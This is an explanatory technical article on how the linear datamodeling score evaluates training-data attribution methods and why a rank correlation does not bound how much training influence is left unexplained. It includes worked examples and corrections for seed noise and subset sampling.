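# What a linear datamodeling score says about the training influence left unexplained

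## How attribution scores are tested by retraining

Training-data attribution traces a machine-learning model's output back to particular training examples. Researchers use it to find mislabelled or poisoned data, choose data for later training runs and investigate why a model behaves as it does. An attribution method starts with one test input, called the query, and one number that summarises the model's behaviour on it, called the model output. It then gives every training example an attribution score, which estimates that example's influence on the model output. A model trained on 50,000 images therefore has 50,000 scores for each query.

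The model output can be the loss on the query, as it often is in work on language models. For classifiers, *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) uses the log-odds of the correct class, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives that class. This margin is 0 when p is 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about 4.6 at 99%. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) had used a similar margin, the model's raw score for the correct class minus its highest raw score for a wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues preferred this to recording only whether each answer was right, which discards the model's confidence.

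Attribution methods compute their scores in different ways. Influence functions use a trained model's gradients to estimate how the output would shift if one training example counted slightly more in the loss. TRAK compresses such gradients by random projection and combines results from several models. Datamodels don't use gradients. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small labelled photographs, and fitted a regression that predicts the output from which photographs were included in training. All of these scores estimate what would have happened with different training data, and the direct way to check them is to retrain.

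### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues proposed the usual check because they saw problems with earlier ones. Inspecting the top-ranked examples by eye is subjective, and two pictures can look alike without one having much influence on the model's output on the other. Comparing scores with a ground truth, such as the effect of leaving out each example in turn, takes too much computation at scale. Testing the scores on a side task, such as finding mislabelled data, gives results that depend on the task. Park and colleagues' check starts from the idea that if a method measures how important each example is, it should predict how the output changes when the training set changes.

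Park and colleagues turn scores into such a prediction by adding them up. They point out that the great majority of attribution methods already treat a group's importance as the sum of its members' importance, some as an axiom and others, like influence functions, through a first-order approximation. They ran the test on CIFAR-10 and other data sets.

1. Draw 100 random subsets of the training set, each with half of the examples. The share kept is the sampling fraction α, here 0.5.
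2. Train five models on each subset, with different random seeds.
3. For a given query, average the five outputs for each subset.
4. For the same query, add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset.
5. Compute the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, between the 100 averages and the 100 sums.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for 2,000 queries and average the correlations.

The whole procedure takes 500 training runs, since every query can reuse the same models. The result is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. In symbols, for subsets S₁ to Sₘ and one query,

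LDS = Spearman( [F(S₁), …, F(Sₘ)], [G(S₁), …, G(Sₘ)] ).

The additive prediction G(S) is the sum of the scores of the examples in S. The expected output F(S) is the model output after training on S, averaged over the randomness of training. For simplicity, the formal definition in *TRAK* treats training as deterministic. In practice it is random, which is why five models are trained on each subset.

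*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) treats the output of a single run as F(S) plus seed noise, which is the variation from sources such as random initialisation and data order. For the median CIFAR-10 query, the paper estimates the variance of the seed noise at 3.43 times the variance of F(S) across subsets. If only one model is trained on each subset, seed noise therefore accounts for roughly three quarters of the variance in the outputs. Averaging five runs per subset divides the noise variance by five, to about 0.7 times the variance of F(S). The remaining noise still pulls the correlation towards zero unless one corrects for it.

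Laboratories do not all use the same retraining protocol. The *Benchmark Functions* documentation for dattri, an open-source attribution library, gives defaults of 100 subsets, half the data in each, and one run per subset. With one run per subset, the same attribution scores would tend to get a lower LDS than under the five-run protocol, so two published figures are comparable only if they are based on the same number of runs per subset.

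Vary and colleagues (2026) still describe the test as standard. In *Bergson* (2026), Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues make it the main validation command in their library for attributing large language models. Another toolkit, quanda, provides 100 ready-made subset models for the test, and its documentation page, *Linear Datamodeling Score (LDS)*, lists it as the toolkit's most computationally demanding benchmark. *RL-IF* (2026) applies the test outside supervised learning, to reinforcement learning. It uses 100 random subsets of 4,096 records of an agent's behaviour and compares the summed scores with the change in performance after retraining without each subset.

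Some methods are now tuned or designed to do well on the LDS. Park and colleagues chose TRAK's threshold for setting small scores to zero by picking the value with the highest LDS. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) uses the LDS as its main measure for language-model pre-training, and its training objective includes a term that rewards effects that add up across examples. A method built this way should do well on the LDS, but separate evidence is needed to show that it does equally well on other questions about influence.

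The main objection to retraining tests is the amount of computation they need. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for language models, notes that the LDS still takes hundreds of retrainings, and argues that retraining tests do not fully measure how useful scores are for a given task. It instead tests the scores on tasks such as selecting training data and filtering toxic text. This is a sensible way to choose a tool, but success at filtering does not show how much of an output's dependence on its training data the scores have captured.

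### Three measures of agreement

The choice of Spearman's correlation over others has consequences, as a small example shows. Suppose a training set has four examples, A, B, C and D, and an attribution method scores them 1, 2, 3 and 5 for some query. There are six ways to keep half of the data. Suppose also that we retrain enough times to remove the seed noise, so that F(S) is known exactly. The last two columns give the best straight-line prediction of F from G (0.74 × G − 2.05) and the residual (F minus that prediction).

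| Subset S | G(S) | F(S) | Rank by G | Rank by F | Best line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 3 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| A, C | 4 | 1.2 | 2 | 3 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| B, C | 5 | 1.1 | 3 | 2 | 1.63 | −0.53 |
| A, D | 6 | 1.3 | 4 | 4 | 2.37 | −1.07 |
| B, D | 7 | 1.4 | 5 | 5 | 3.11 | −1.71 |
| C, D | 8 | 6.0 | 6 | 6 | 3.84 | 2.16 |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points (G, F) follow a straight line. It is the covariance of G and F divided by the product of their standard deviations. For the data in the table, it is 12.9 / √(17.5 × 19.3), or 0.70, where 12.9 is the sum of the products of the deviations of G and F from their means, and 17.5 and 19.3 are the sums of their squared deviations.

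The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Only two neighbouring subsets have swapped places, so the correlation is 0.94. The size of the jump from 1.4 to 6.0 in the last row doesn't affect it, because any value above 1.4 would also give 0.94.

R-squared is the fraction of the variance of F that a prediction accounts for, that is, 1 minus the sum of squared residuals divided by the total sum of squares of F around its mean. For the best line, R-squared is the explained share and always equals the square of the Pearson correlation. Here it is 1 − 9.79 / 19.3, or 0.49. R-squared can also be computed for the raw prediction, with no rescaling. If the sums 3 to 8 are used as direct forecasts of the output, the squared errors add up to 84.5 and R-squared is −3.4, far worse than always guessing the mean.

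So the same scores get 0.94, 0.70 or 0.49. The toy case is an unfavorable one, because the model answers the query confidently only if it has seen C and D together. The gap between the two correlations is usually smaller in measured cases. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text 400 times and reported both correlations for four methods, averaged over 50 queries. The Spearman and Pearson correlations were 0.983 and 0.979 for MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run; 0.387 and 0.431 for SOURCE, which approximates that calculation in a few segments; 0.257 and 0.295 for EK-FAC, a form of influence function; and 0.184 and 0.206 for TrackStar, which compresses the gradients so that it can scale. Vary and colleagues found that the two correlations differed by no more than about 0.02 across 220 settings of their own.

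These results make the Spearman figure a fair substitute for the Pearson figure on the data sets where the two have been compared, but the definition of the LDS does not guarantee this for other data sets. Rank correlation is practical because attribution methods produce scores on different scales, and it allows them to be compared without a common unit, although it does not measure the size of an error.

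### Four meanings of unexplained influence

Someone who has an LDS and wants to know how much influence the attribution scores missed could mean any of four quantities. These differ even in the toy table, and an auditor would use each for a different purpose.

The unexplained share of variance is 1 minus the explained share, or 51% in the toy case. Before relying on a ranking or choosing between two methods, an auditor can use it to judge whether a set of scores captures most of the way an output depends on the training data or only a small part. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same quantity, 1 − R², as an index of how far a model's outcomes depart from any additive prediction. There it describes the data and the training process rather than a particular method's scores. In both uses the share has no units and is specific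 to how the subsets are drawn, so a figure for random halves may not hold for subsets that keep 90% of the data.

The root-mean-square residual measures the typical prediction error in units of model output. In the toy table it is 1.28 units of log-odds, which is enough to move a predicted probability from 73% to 43%. An auditor using the scores as a forecast needs this figure to judge how far off the prediction would be if the developer retrained on another random half of the data, and whether the answer could change. The share of variance left unexplained isn't enough to work this out without the spread of the outputs. If F(S) has a standard deviation of 0.1 across subsets, scores that leave 80% of the variance unexplained have a typical residual of only 0.09. If the standard deviation is 3, scores that leave just 10% unexplained have a typical residual of 0.95.

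Ilyas and colleagues reported their datamodels' mean squared error on fresh subsets and compared it with the error that seed noise would cause even if F(S) were known exactly. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) also uses mean squared error to judge whether an attribution is correct. Papers that report only an LDS omit this error.

Auditors often want to know what the output would have been without a particular document, the works of one publisher or a batch of data from a dubious supplier. The true effect of removing one example or a group is F for the full training set minus F for the training set without it. The additive prediction of that effect is the sum of the scores of the removed examples, and the error is the difference between the true effect and the prediction.

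An average over random subsets can hide a large gap of this kind. In the toy case, replacing A with C raises the output by 4.7 if the other example is D, but by only 0.1 if it is B. The scores predict a rise of 2 in both cases, or about 1.5 after the best rescaling. An example's average influence is the mean change in F from adding it to a random subset of the other examples. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) works with averages of this type. An auditor should know whether a claim refers to this average or to the effect in a particular training set, since an example can matter a good deal on average but hardly at all in the full training set, where other examples may have the same effect.

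Direct tests by retraining also tend to report correlations. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test that chose 50 training examples at random before computing any scores. For each of 50 seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each left out a different one of those examples, for a total of 2,550 runs. The result is a rank correlation over the 50 examples. Ilyas and colleagues removed chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 CIFAR-10 images and found a Spearman correlation of 0.98 and a Pearson correlation of 0.96 between predicted and true effects. This is strong evidence that datamodels extend well beyond random halves of the training set. But these figures pool removals of very different sizes, which can raise a correlation by spreading out the points, and they do not measure the error for any one group.

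The largest error over all possible removals matters to an auditor who suspects no particular examples but needs to rule out, for instance, that a handful of poisoned examples with unremarkable scores controls the output. Random subsets help very little here, because a random half of CIFAR-10 has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of leaving out a particular set of 40 images, and even then it also leaves out 24,960 others.

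In a brittleness test, researchers use the scores to look for a small set of training examples whose removal makes the model get the query wrong, then retrain without that set to confirm the effect. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) lists brittleness, the LDS and leave-one-out correlation as the measures that do not depend on an application. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) includes a brittleness test because the test has become standard, although the scores the paper proposes have a different aim.

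Ilyas and colleagues used datamodels to estimate how many training images must be removed to flip a model's predictions on 300 CIFAR-10 test images. For a fifth of the test images, they estimated that removing fewer than 40 well-chosen training images would be enough. The best competing method gave an estimate of more than 600 for the same fifth, which would make these predictions seem about fifteen times as robust as the datamodel estimate does. The datamodel figure is itself an upper limit, because finding a set of 40 images that flips a prediction doesn't rule out a smaller set that would also flip it.

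## Why a rank correlation alone gives no bound

An LDS of 0.9 does not limit how much influence the scores have missed, because the Spearman correlation uses only the order of the predictions G(S) and the outputs F(S). A change to the scores that keeps the sums G(S) in the same order leaves the LDS unchanged, even if it makes an example's predicted influence ten times larger or reverses its sign.

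### Changes to the scores that the LDS cannot detect

Multiplying every attribution score by the same positive number multiplies each subset's sum by that number, so the subsets keep their order. Heidari and colleagues note that any strictly increasing transformation of the predictions also preserves this order, and they report squared errors to test the predictions' magnitudes.

Adding the same constant to every score also leaves the rank correlation unchanged if all the subsets have the same size, as they do in Park and colleagues' definition. Each subset contains αn of the n training examples, so adding b to every score adds bαn to every sum. In the toy example, the scores for training examples A, B, C and D were 1, 2, 3 and 5. Subtracting 4 from each gives −3, −2, −1 and 1. All six sums fall by 8, and the Spearman correlation is still 0.94. But the original scores predict that removing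 A lowers the output by 1, while the new scores predict that removing A raises it by 3.

Two subsets of equal size differ only by swaps, so the LDS tests only swaps. Both sets of scores predict that replacing A with C raises the output by 2. An auditor who wants to know whether a document helped or harmed needs the effect of removing it, which depends on the level of the scores as well as the differences between them. Subsets of varying size would provide some evidence about the level.

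Influence functions show how a method can get the overall level of its predictions wrong without affecting its LDS. In the standard formula, an example's score is linear in the gradient of its training loss. At an unregularised minimum these gradients sum to zero, so the scores do too, and the predicted effect of removing a random half of the data is zero on average. If the real model becomes much less confident when trained on only half the data, every prediction is off by about the same amount, and the LDS is unaffected.

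The Pearson correlation and the explained share are blind to the same two changes. To see what a wrong scale costs, one needs an R-squared for predictions that nobody has rescaled. Geertsema and Geertsema (2026), in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, use one to test predictions of how a model responds to changed training labels, because correlations ignore scale. They split it into three parts:

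R² = 2ra − a² − b².

Here r is the Pearson correlation, a is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the true values, and b is the difference between their means divided by the standard deviation of the true values. If the means agree, the explained share is largest when a = r, where it equals r². If the scores are scaled so that a = cr instead, the explained share is r²(2c − c²).

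Halving well-scaled scores therefore reduces the explained share by a quarter. Doubling them reduces it to zero, so the predictions do no better than always guessing the mean, and tripling them gives an R-squared of −3r². Halving perfect scores raises the mean squared residual from zero to a quarter of the variance of F. If F has a standard deviation of 3 units of log-odds across subsets, the typical error is then 1.5 units, enough to turn a predicted probability of 73% into 38%. The LDS remains 1 after the halving, even though the change would matter to anyone paid in proportion to the scores.

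### Three cases where order and explained share disagree

A high LDS does not guarantee a high explained share, even though the explained share already allows for the best linear rescaling. The three cases below show this, assuming a large training set and no seed noise. The last column gives the share of the variance of F that the best increasing function of G accounts for. That function need not be linear.

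| Case | Spearman | Explained share | Share after the best increasing recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| F is an exponential function of G | 1 | 0.001 | 1 |
| F jumps when seven given examples are all present | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| G and F share only one rare, large jump | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

In the first case, G has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and F = exp(3G). The two always rank subsets identically. But F is close to zero for most subsets and enormous for a few, and a straight line fits that shape very badly. For F = exp(sG), the covariance of G and F is s·exp(s²/2) and the variance of F is exp(s²)(exp(s²) − 1), so the explained share is

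s² / (exp(s²) − 1).

At s = 3 this is 9 / 8,102, or 0.0011. The scores still determine F, so anyone who knew the curve could use them to predict every output exactly.

Something similar can happen when researchers change the output they measure, for example from loss to perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. Suppose a set of scores predicts the loss perfectly and the loss is normally distributed across subsets. The same scores then explain 99.5% of the variance in perplexity if the loss has a standard deviation of 0.1, 88% if it is 0.5, and 58% if it is 1. The distortion is small when retraining on another random half barely changes the output, and it grows quickly as the output varies more.

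In the second case, F equals G plus a jump of 20 standard deviations of G, which occurs only when seven given examples are all in the subset. Their scores are too small to affect G noticeably. A random half of a large data set contains all seven with probability p = 1/2⁷, or 1/128. With G scaled to variance 1, the jump adds 400 × p(1 − p), or 3.10, to the variance, so the explained share is 1 / 4.10, or 0.24. The ranking hardly changes, because only one subset in 128 moves to the top, and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 2p(1 − p), or 0.984. If the jump were 100 standard deviations, the correlation would still be 0.984, but the explained share would fall to 0.013.

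Recalibration doesn't help here, because G contains almost no information about whether the seven examples are present. They have a joint effect, which a sum of per-example scores can hardly express. A theorem by Heidari and colleagues gives a reason to expect such effects. In it, a model answers a query correctly only if the training subset contains every group of data that the answer requires. A question that takes several reasoning steps, each relying on a fact from a different source, could behave like this.

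A test with 100 subsets misses the jump if none of them contains all seven examples, which has probability (127/128)¹⁰⁰, or 46%. F then equals G on every subset tested, and the measured Spearman and Pearson correlations are both exactly 1, so reporting the Pearson correlation as well would not alert an auditor to the jump.

In the third case, by contrast, the LDS is close to zero although the scores are right about the one example that matters and the explained share is high. Suppose each subset keeps 99% of the data, and leaving out one example lowers both G and F by 50 standard deviations of their ordinary variation. Apart from this example, G and F are unrelated. The example is missing from 1% of subsets, so it adds 2,500 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 24.75, to an ordinary variance of 1 in each quantity. The Pearson correlation is therefore 24.75 / 25.75, or 0.96, and the explained share is 0.92.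 But in the other 99% of subsets, the order of F is unrelated to the order of G, so the Spearman correlation is only 3 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.03.

This case needs a sampling fraction near 0 or 1. When each subset contains half of the data, the scores in a subset and those in its complement always add up to the same total, so G has a symmetric distribution, and a sum of many scores does not have rare, extreme values. A single dominant example is in half of the subsets, which splits them into two equal clusters. If the clusters are 10 standard deviations apart and G and F are otherwise unrelated, the explained share is again 0.92 but the Spearman correlation is 0.75. The LDS can still understate the explained share under the usual protocol, though by much less.

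Without further assumptions, the LDS gives neither a lower nor an upper bound on the share of training influence explained. That share can be almost zero even when the score is perfect, and it can exceed nine tenths when the score is near zero.

### Ranking and magnitude in trained models

These cases are constructed, but correct rankings also occur with wrong magnitudes on real data. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) used influence functions to predict how removing a group of training examples would change a logistic regression model. They then removed each group, retrained the model and compared the actual changes with the predictions.

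The main experiments used five data sets: hospital readmissions, spam emails, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and sentences about chemicals and diseases. For each, Koh and colleagues built about 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. They tried to make the approximation fail by grouping examples that would affect the model in similar ways, such as those with similar features or gradients, or with large influence on the same query. They also included random groups.

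The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99 in these experiments. A separate study used natural groups, each made up of the examples one crowdworker had written for a language-inference data set, and found correlations between 0.77 and 0.86. Yet the absolute and relative errors were often large. The predictions usually had the right sign but were too small. For the loss on a query, however, they were reliably too small only for groups whose removal raised the loss.

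The mechanism is easiest to see when a group consists of m copies of one example. An influence function uses the curvature of the training loss on the full data set, which determines how strongly the data hold the model's parameters in place. Removing the group also removes its share of that curvature, so the parameters move further than predicted. Koh and colleagues derive a more accurate estimate, based on a single step of Newton's method:

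actual effect ≈ predicted effect / (1 − mh),

where h is the share of the curvature, in the example's own direction, that one copy supplies. If the copies together supply half of it, the actual effect is about twice the prediction. If they supply 90%, it is about ten times the prediction. If mh were the same for every group, the ranking would be perfect and every prediction would be too small by the same factor, just as with the halved scores.

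The theory doesn't require this factor to be similar across groups. Koh and colleagues built a synthetic data set with copies of four distinct points, two on each of two axes, and made the factor large on one axis and small on the other. When they plotted the influence-function predictions against the Newton estimates, the results fell on two separate lines and the correlation was poor. In another synthetic example, with 120 training points, they searched for pairs of points and a query for which the prediction would fail. For some pairs, the influence function and the more accurate estimate had opposite signs.

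The high correlations are therefore a pattern observed in the data sets tested. The groups also varied a hundredfold in size, which may have made them easier to rank. Koh and colleagues left open whether the pattern holds for neural networks. Stronger regularisation, which penalises large parameters, reduced the errors and raised the correlations in their experiments.

Their results also include a natural example of a monotone transformation. In logistic regression, the loss on a query decreases as the log-odds of the correct class increase, so ranking groups by their effect on the loss reverses the order given by their effect on the log-odds. Influence functions were still less accurate for the loss than for the log-odds, because they approximate the loss curve with a straight line.

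### What random projection does to TRAK's scores

TRAK has a different source of error, the random projection that shortens each example's gradient from d numbers, one per model parameter, to k. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) proves how this projection affects the size of the scores when the model has fewer parameters than training examples. It compares two extremes: a related case, where the query is a training example and the score is that example's influence on its own prediction, and an unrelated case, where the query is independent of the training data.

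Projecting from d dimensions to k multiplies related scores by a factor of order k/d and limits unrelated scores to about √(k/d) of their usual size. For example, keeping a quarter of the dimensions cuts related scores to about a quarter and unrelated scores to about half, which narrows the gap between them. Before projection, related scores are larger than unrelated ones by a factor of order ‖β‖, the length of the true parameter vector. Projection reduces this factor to order ‖β‖√(k/d), so k must be well above d/‖β‖² for related scores to stay clearly larger.

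Tong and colleagues checked this in a simulated three-class problem with 200 parameters. The table gives the 5th percentile of the related scores and the 95th percentile of the unrelated scores, both in absolute value. If the ratio of the first to the second is above 1, the two groups barely overlap.

| Quantity | Weak related score | Strong unrelated score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect of removal | 0.111 | 0.067 | 1.66 |
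| TRAK without projection | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| k = 75% of d | 0.135 | 0.096 | 1.42 |
| k = 50% of d | 0.081 | 0.073 | 1.11 |
| k = 25% of d | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.89 |
| k = 10% of d | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.42 |

The second row is already too high by more than half. TRAK treats the model as linear in its parameters, and Tong and colleagues prove that the error from this approximation can be as large as the influence itself. Projection then lowers the scores, and at k = 10% of d a weak related score is about a ninth of the true effect. The two errors partly cancel at intermediate values of k, but a user who sees only the scores cannot tell how much.

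TRAK can still separate large influences from small ones if k is big enough, but it does not preserve the exact ranking. Tong and colleagues also trained a simple linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and, for each of 100 test images, ranked 100 sampled training images by their true influence and by TRAK's scores. Without projection, TRAK correctly identified the most influential training image for 75 of the 100 test images. With k at 75%, 50% and 25% of d, this fell to 68, 44 and 26. No version reproduced the full top ten in the right order for any test image. At k = 25% of d, about a third of the true top ten appeared in TRAK's top ten, compared with a tenth expected by chance.

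Averaging scores over M independently trained models and projections only partly solves the problem. It shrinks unrelated scores by a factor of √M, which makes them easier to distinguish from related scores, but related scores remain at k/d of their proper size. TRAK averages two factors of the score separately before multiplying them, which can add a further bias that doesn't disappear as M grows.

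These proofs do not cover most neural networks, which have more parameters than training examples. Tong and colleagues offer only a preliminary analysis of that setting, with added regularisation, in which the same rates appear under similar conditions. Practitioners also compress gradients far more than the simulations do. When Vary and colleagues applied TRAK to a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, they projected each gradient to 2,048 numbers. Reading the resulting scores as changes in the model's output would be unwise without comparing them with retrained models, even if their LDS is high.

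### What agreement in order does establish

For a single query, a high Spearman correlation is evidence that the scores usually predict which of two random subsets would produce the higher output. Kendall's tau measures this directly, as the probability that G and F order two random subsets the same way minus the probability that they order them in opposite ways. In the toy example, G and F agree on the order of 14 of the 15 pairs of subsets, so tau is 14/15 − 1/15, or 0.87. A tau of 0.6 means that the scores order 80% of pairs correctly.

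Spearman's correlation has a less convenient interpretation, which involves three random subsets. The first is compared with the second using G, and with the third using F. The correlation is three times the difference between the probability that the two comparisons agree and the probability that they disagree. This correlation limits tau but doesn't determine it. James Durbin and Alan Stuart proved in 1951 that the share of pairs in the wrong order is at most √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the Spearman correlation. A correlation of 0.9 therefore guarantees that at least 77% of pairs are in the right order, whatever the distributions of G and F. At 0.5 or below, the inequality doesn't guarantee that more than half of pairs are in the right order. If G and F are jointly normal, the share in the right order is 86% at a correlation of 0.9 and 64% at 0.4.

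These guarantees apply to the full population of random subsets of the size tested, and a correlation measured on 100 of them has sampling error. They also apply to pairs of subsets, not pairs of training examples. A list of the ten most influential examples depends on individual scores, and a few wrong scores among 50,000 may barely affect how random halves of the training set are ranked.

Inferring the explained share from a rank correlation requires an assumption about how G and F vary together. If they are jointly normal, the Spearman correlation determines the Pearson correlation and therefore the explained share. Vary and colleagues' measurements support this as an approximation, but they use only 300 or 400 subsets per data set. A jump that needs twelve particular examples would occur in about one in 4,096 random halves of the training data, so it would have only about a 9% chance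 of appearing in any of 400 subsets.

A limit on the output is easier to defend, since a probability must lie between 0 and 1. It caps the damage that a rare event can do: if the output has a range of width L, an event with probability p can add at most pL² to the mean squared residual. This doesn't bound the explained share, because the rest of the variation in F may be smaller still. It does give a bound on the residual after recalibration. Some increasing function of G must have a mean squared residual of at most

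2L² × ((1 − ρ)/12)^(1/3).

If we convert G and F to percentile ranks between 0 and 1, the mean squared difference between the two ranks is (1 − ρ)/6. We can then predict F by the output value whose percentile rank equals that of G. An error occurs only when the two ranks fall on opposite sides of some threshold. If a fraction m of subsets cross a threshold in each direction, the mean squared difference in ranks is at least 2m³, so m is at most the cube root of (1 − ρ)/12. The mean squared residual is at most 2mL².

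This bound is very weak. At a Spearman correlation of 0.99, it allows a typical error of 0.43L, while always guessing the middle of the range guarantees an error of at most 0.5L. At 0.999, it still allows 0.30L. For log-odds, the output that TRAK uses for classifiers, L is finite only if the probabilities stay a fixed distance from 0 and 1. Fitting the recalibration curve also requires the retrained models' outputs, which the published LDS does not include.

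## Estimating the unexplained share from a reported score

Converting an LDS into an explained share requires assuming that G(S) and F(S) are jointly normal across random subsets. Vary and colleagues derived most of the conversion to measure the LDS with less compute, and the remaining step is to square their corrected correlation. Suppose a query has a measured score ρ, based on M subsets with R training runs each.

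1. Correct ρ for the limited number of subsets, using Kendall's tau.
2. Convert the Spearman correlation into a Pearson correlation with r = 2 sin(πρ/6).
3. Multiply r by √(1 + λ/R) to undo the effect of seed noise. The noise-to-signal ratio λ is the variance of the seed noise divided by the variance of F(S) across subsets.
4. Square the result to get the explained share, and subtract that from 1 to get the unexplained share.

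The table below leaves out the subset correction, which is tiny with 100 or more subsets. The last two columns assume five runs per subset and use the values of λ that Vary and colleagues measured for the median query on Wikipedia text (0.39) and on CIFAR-10 (3.43).

| LDS | Pearson correlation | Unexplained share, no noise correction | Unexplained share, λ = 0.39 | Unexplained share, λ = 3.43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
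| 0.3 | 0.31 | 90% | 89% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 73% | 71% | 55% |
| 0.7 | 0.72 | 49% | 45% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 18% | 11% | impossible |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 9% | 2% | impossible |

Attribution scores with an LDS of 0.5 leave most of the variance unexplained in every column. The noise level can matter more than the LDS. At an LDS of 0.7, the unexplained share could be 45% or only 13%, depending on the noise. Two entries are impossible because even perfect attribution scores would get an LDS of only 0.75 at their noise level.

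### From the measured score to a Pearson correlation

The three-subset comparison behind Spearman's correlation uses one subset to compare G and a different one to compare F. With only M subsets, the ranks also include cases in which both comparisons use the same subset. Those cases measure Kendall's tau (τ) instead, so the expected value of the measured score is

((M − 2)ρ + 3τ) / (M + 1).

The measured score is too low on average whenever τ is smaller than ρ. In the jointly normal case, this is true for any positive correlation below 1. Vary and colleagues use a correction that Hoeffding published in 1948, which multiplies the measured score by M + 1, subtracts three times the measured τ, and divides the result by M − 2. The corrected score is right on average for any continuous distributions.

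Under joint normality, the bias is at most 0.006 with 100 subsets, so a reader with only a published score and no tau can usually skip this correction. Park and colleagues suggested using 100 to 500 models to estimate the LDS. With four subsets the bias can reach 0.12, and averaging over thousands of queries does not remove it, because it shifts every query's score in the same direction. Vary and colleagues tested the correction on TRAK's scores for CIFAR-10, using the LDS from 300 subsets as the reference. Corrected scores from 32 subsets were as accurate as uncorrected scores from 96, and with four subsets the typical error was 3.2% of the reference.

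The sine in the conversion formula comes from the same three-subset comparison. The differences G(S₁) − G(S₂) and F(S₁) − F(S₃) have only S₁ in common, so their correlation is r/2. Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation c have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(c)/π. Putting this probability, with c = r/2, into the three-subset formula for Spearman's correlation gives

ρ = (6/π) arcsin(r/2).

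Solving for r gives the formula in the list. The conversion changes a correlation by at most 0.018 and its square by at most 0.024, so squaring the LDS directly is a tolerable shortcut if the normal model is roughly right.

The GPT-2 results of Quirke and colleagues provide an outside check on the formula. Applied to their Spearman correlations, it overestimates the Pearson correlation by 0.006 for MAGIC and underestimates it by 0.01 to 0.03 for SOURCE, EK-FAC and TrackStar. For SOURCE, the formula gives an explained share of 16%, while the measured Pearson correlation gives 19%. Sampling error is a bigger problem, because even with 400 retrained models, their 95% interval for SOURCE's LDS runs from 0.348 to 0.426, which gives an explained share of 13% to 20%.

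### Correcting for seed noise

If the retraining seeds are independent of the attribution scores, seed noise does not change the covariance between the outputs and G(S). It does make the outputs more variable: the average of R runs has the variance of F(S) plus 1/R of the noise variance. The measured Pearson correlation is therefore

r(measured) = r / √(1 + λ/R).

Charles Spearman described this shrinkage, called attenuation, in 1904, along with the correction that reverses it. Neither depends on normal distributions.

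Estimating λ takes at least two runs per subset. Vary and colleagues first estimate the variance of the seed noise by computing the variance of the output across the R runs for each subset, with R − 1 as the divisor, and averaging over subsets. They then take the variance of the subset averages, which still contains 1/R of the noise variance, and subtract that part to get the variance of F(S). Suppose that, with two runs per subset, the noise variance is 0.8 and the variance of the subset averages is 0.6. The variance of F(S) is then 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2, and λ is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

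They measured λ in three large banks of retrained models, each model trained on a random half of the data. The banks contain small image classifiers (ResNet-9) trained on CIFAR-10, BERT language models fine-tuned on QNLI (deciding whether a sentence answers a question), and GPT-2 language models fine-tuned on WikiText-2 (a collection of Wikipedia articles). The final column below shows the score that perfect attribution scores would get on a query with the median λ.

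| Bank | Subsets | Runs per subset | Queries | Median λ | Highest possible LDS with five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 300 | 40 | 2,000 | 3.43 | 0.75 |
| QNLI | 400 | 20 | 2,000 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| WikiText-2 | 400 | 20 | 481 | 0.39 | 0.96 |

The image classifiers start from random parameters, whereas the language models start from a pretrained checkpoint. This probably explains much of the difference in noise.

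In the WikiText-2 bank, for example, EK-FAC scores averaged over ten models got an LDS of 0.464 with five runs per subset. With 400 subsets, the subset correction is about 0.001. Converting the LDS to a Pearson correlation gives 0.481, and the noise correction, a factor of √(1 + 0.39/5) or 1.038, raises this to 0.500. Squaring gives an explained share of about 0.25, which leaves about three quarters of the variance in the expected output unexplained. Without the noise correction the explained share would be 0.23, so noise accounts for little of the low score.

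The attenuation formula can also be used to compare scores from different retraining protocols. For a CIFAR-10 query with the median λ, an LDS of 0.30 with one run per subset is equivalent to about 0.49 with five runs.

When a paper does not report λ, leaving out the noise correction overestimates the unexplained share, provided the other assumptions hold. Using λ from another experiment is safe only if the training recipe and sampling fraction match. If effects are roughly additive, the variance of F(S) is proportional to α(1 − α), so leaving out 1% of the data instead of half makes the variance about 25 times smaller. With the same seed noise, λ on CIFAR-10 would rise from 3.43 to almost 90, and even perfect attribution scores would get an LDS of only about 0.22 with five runs per subset.

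### Dividing a budget between subsets and seeds

With a fixed total of N training runs, increasing the number of runs per subset, R, leaves fewer subsets. Vary and colleagues prove that, without the noise correction, the error in the Pearson correlation is of order √(R/N) + λ/R. The first term comes from having too few subsets, and the second is the attenuation that averaging has not removed. The best R grows in proportion to the cube root of N, and halving the error takes eight times as many runs. With the correction, R can stay fixed at two or more, and halving the error takes only four times as many runs.

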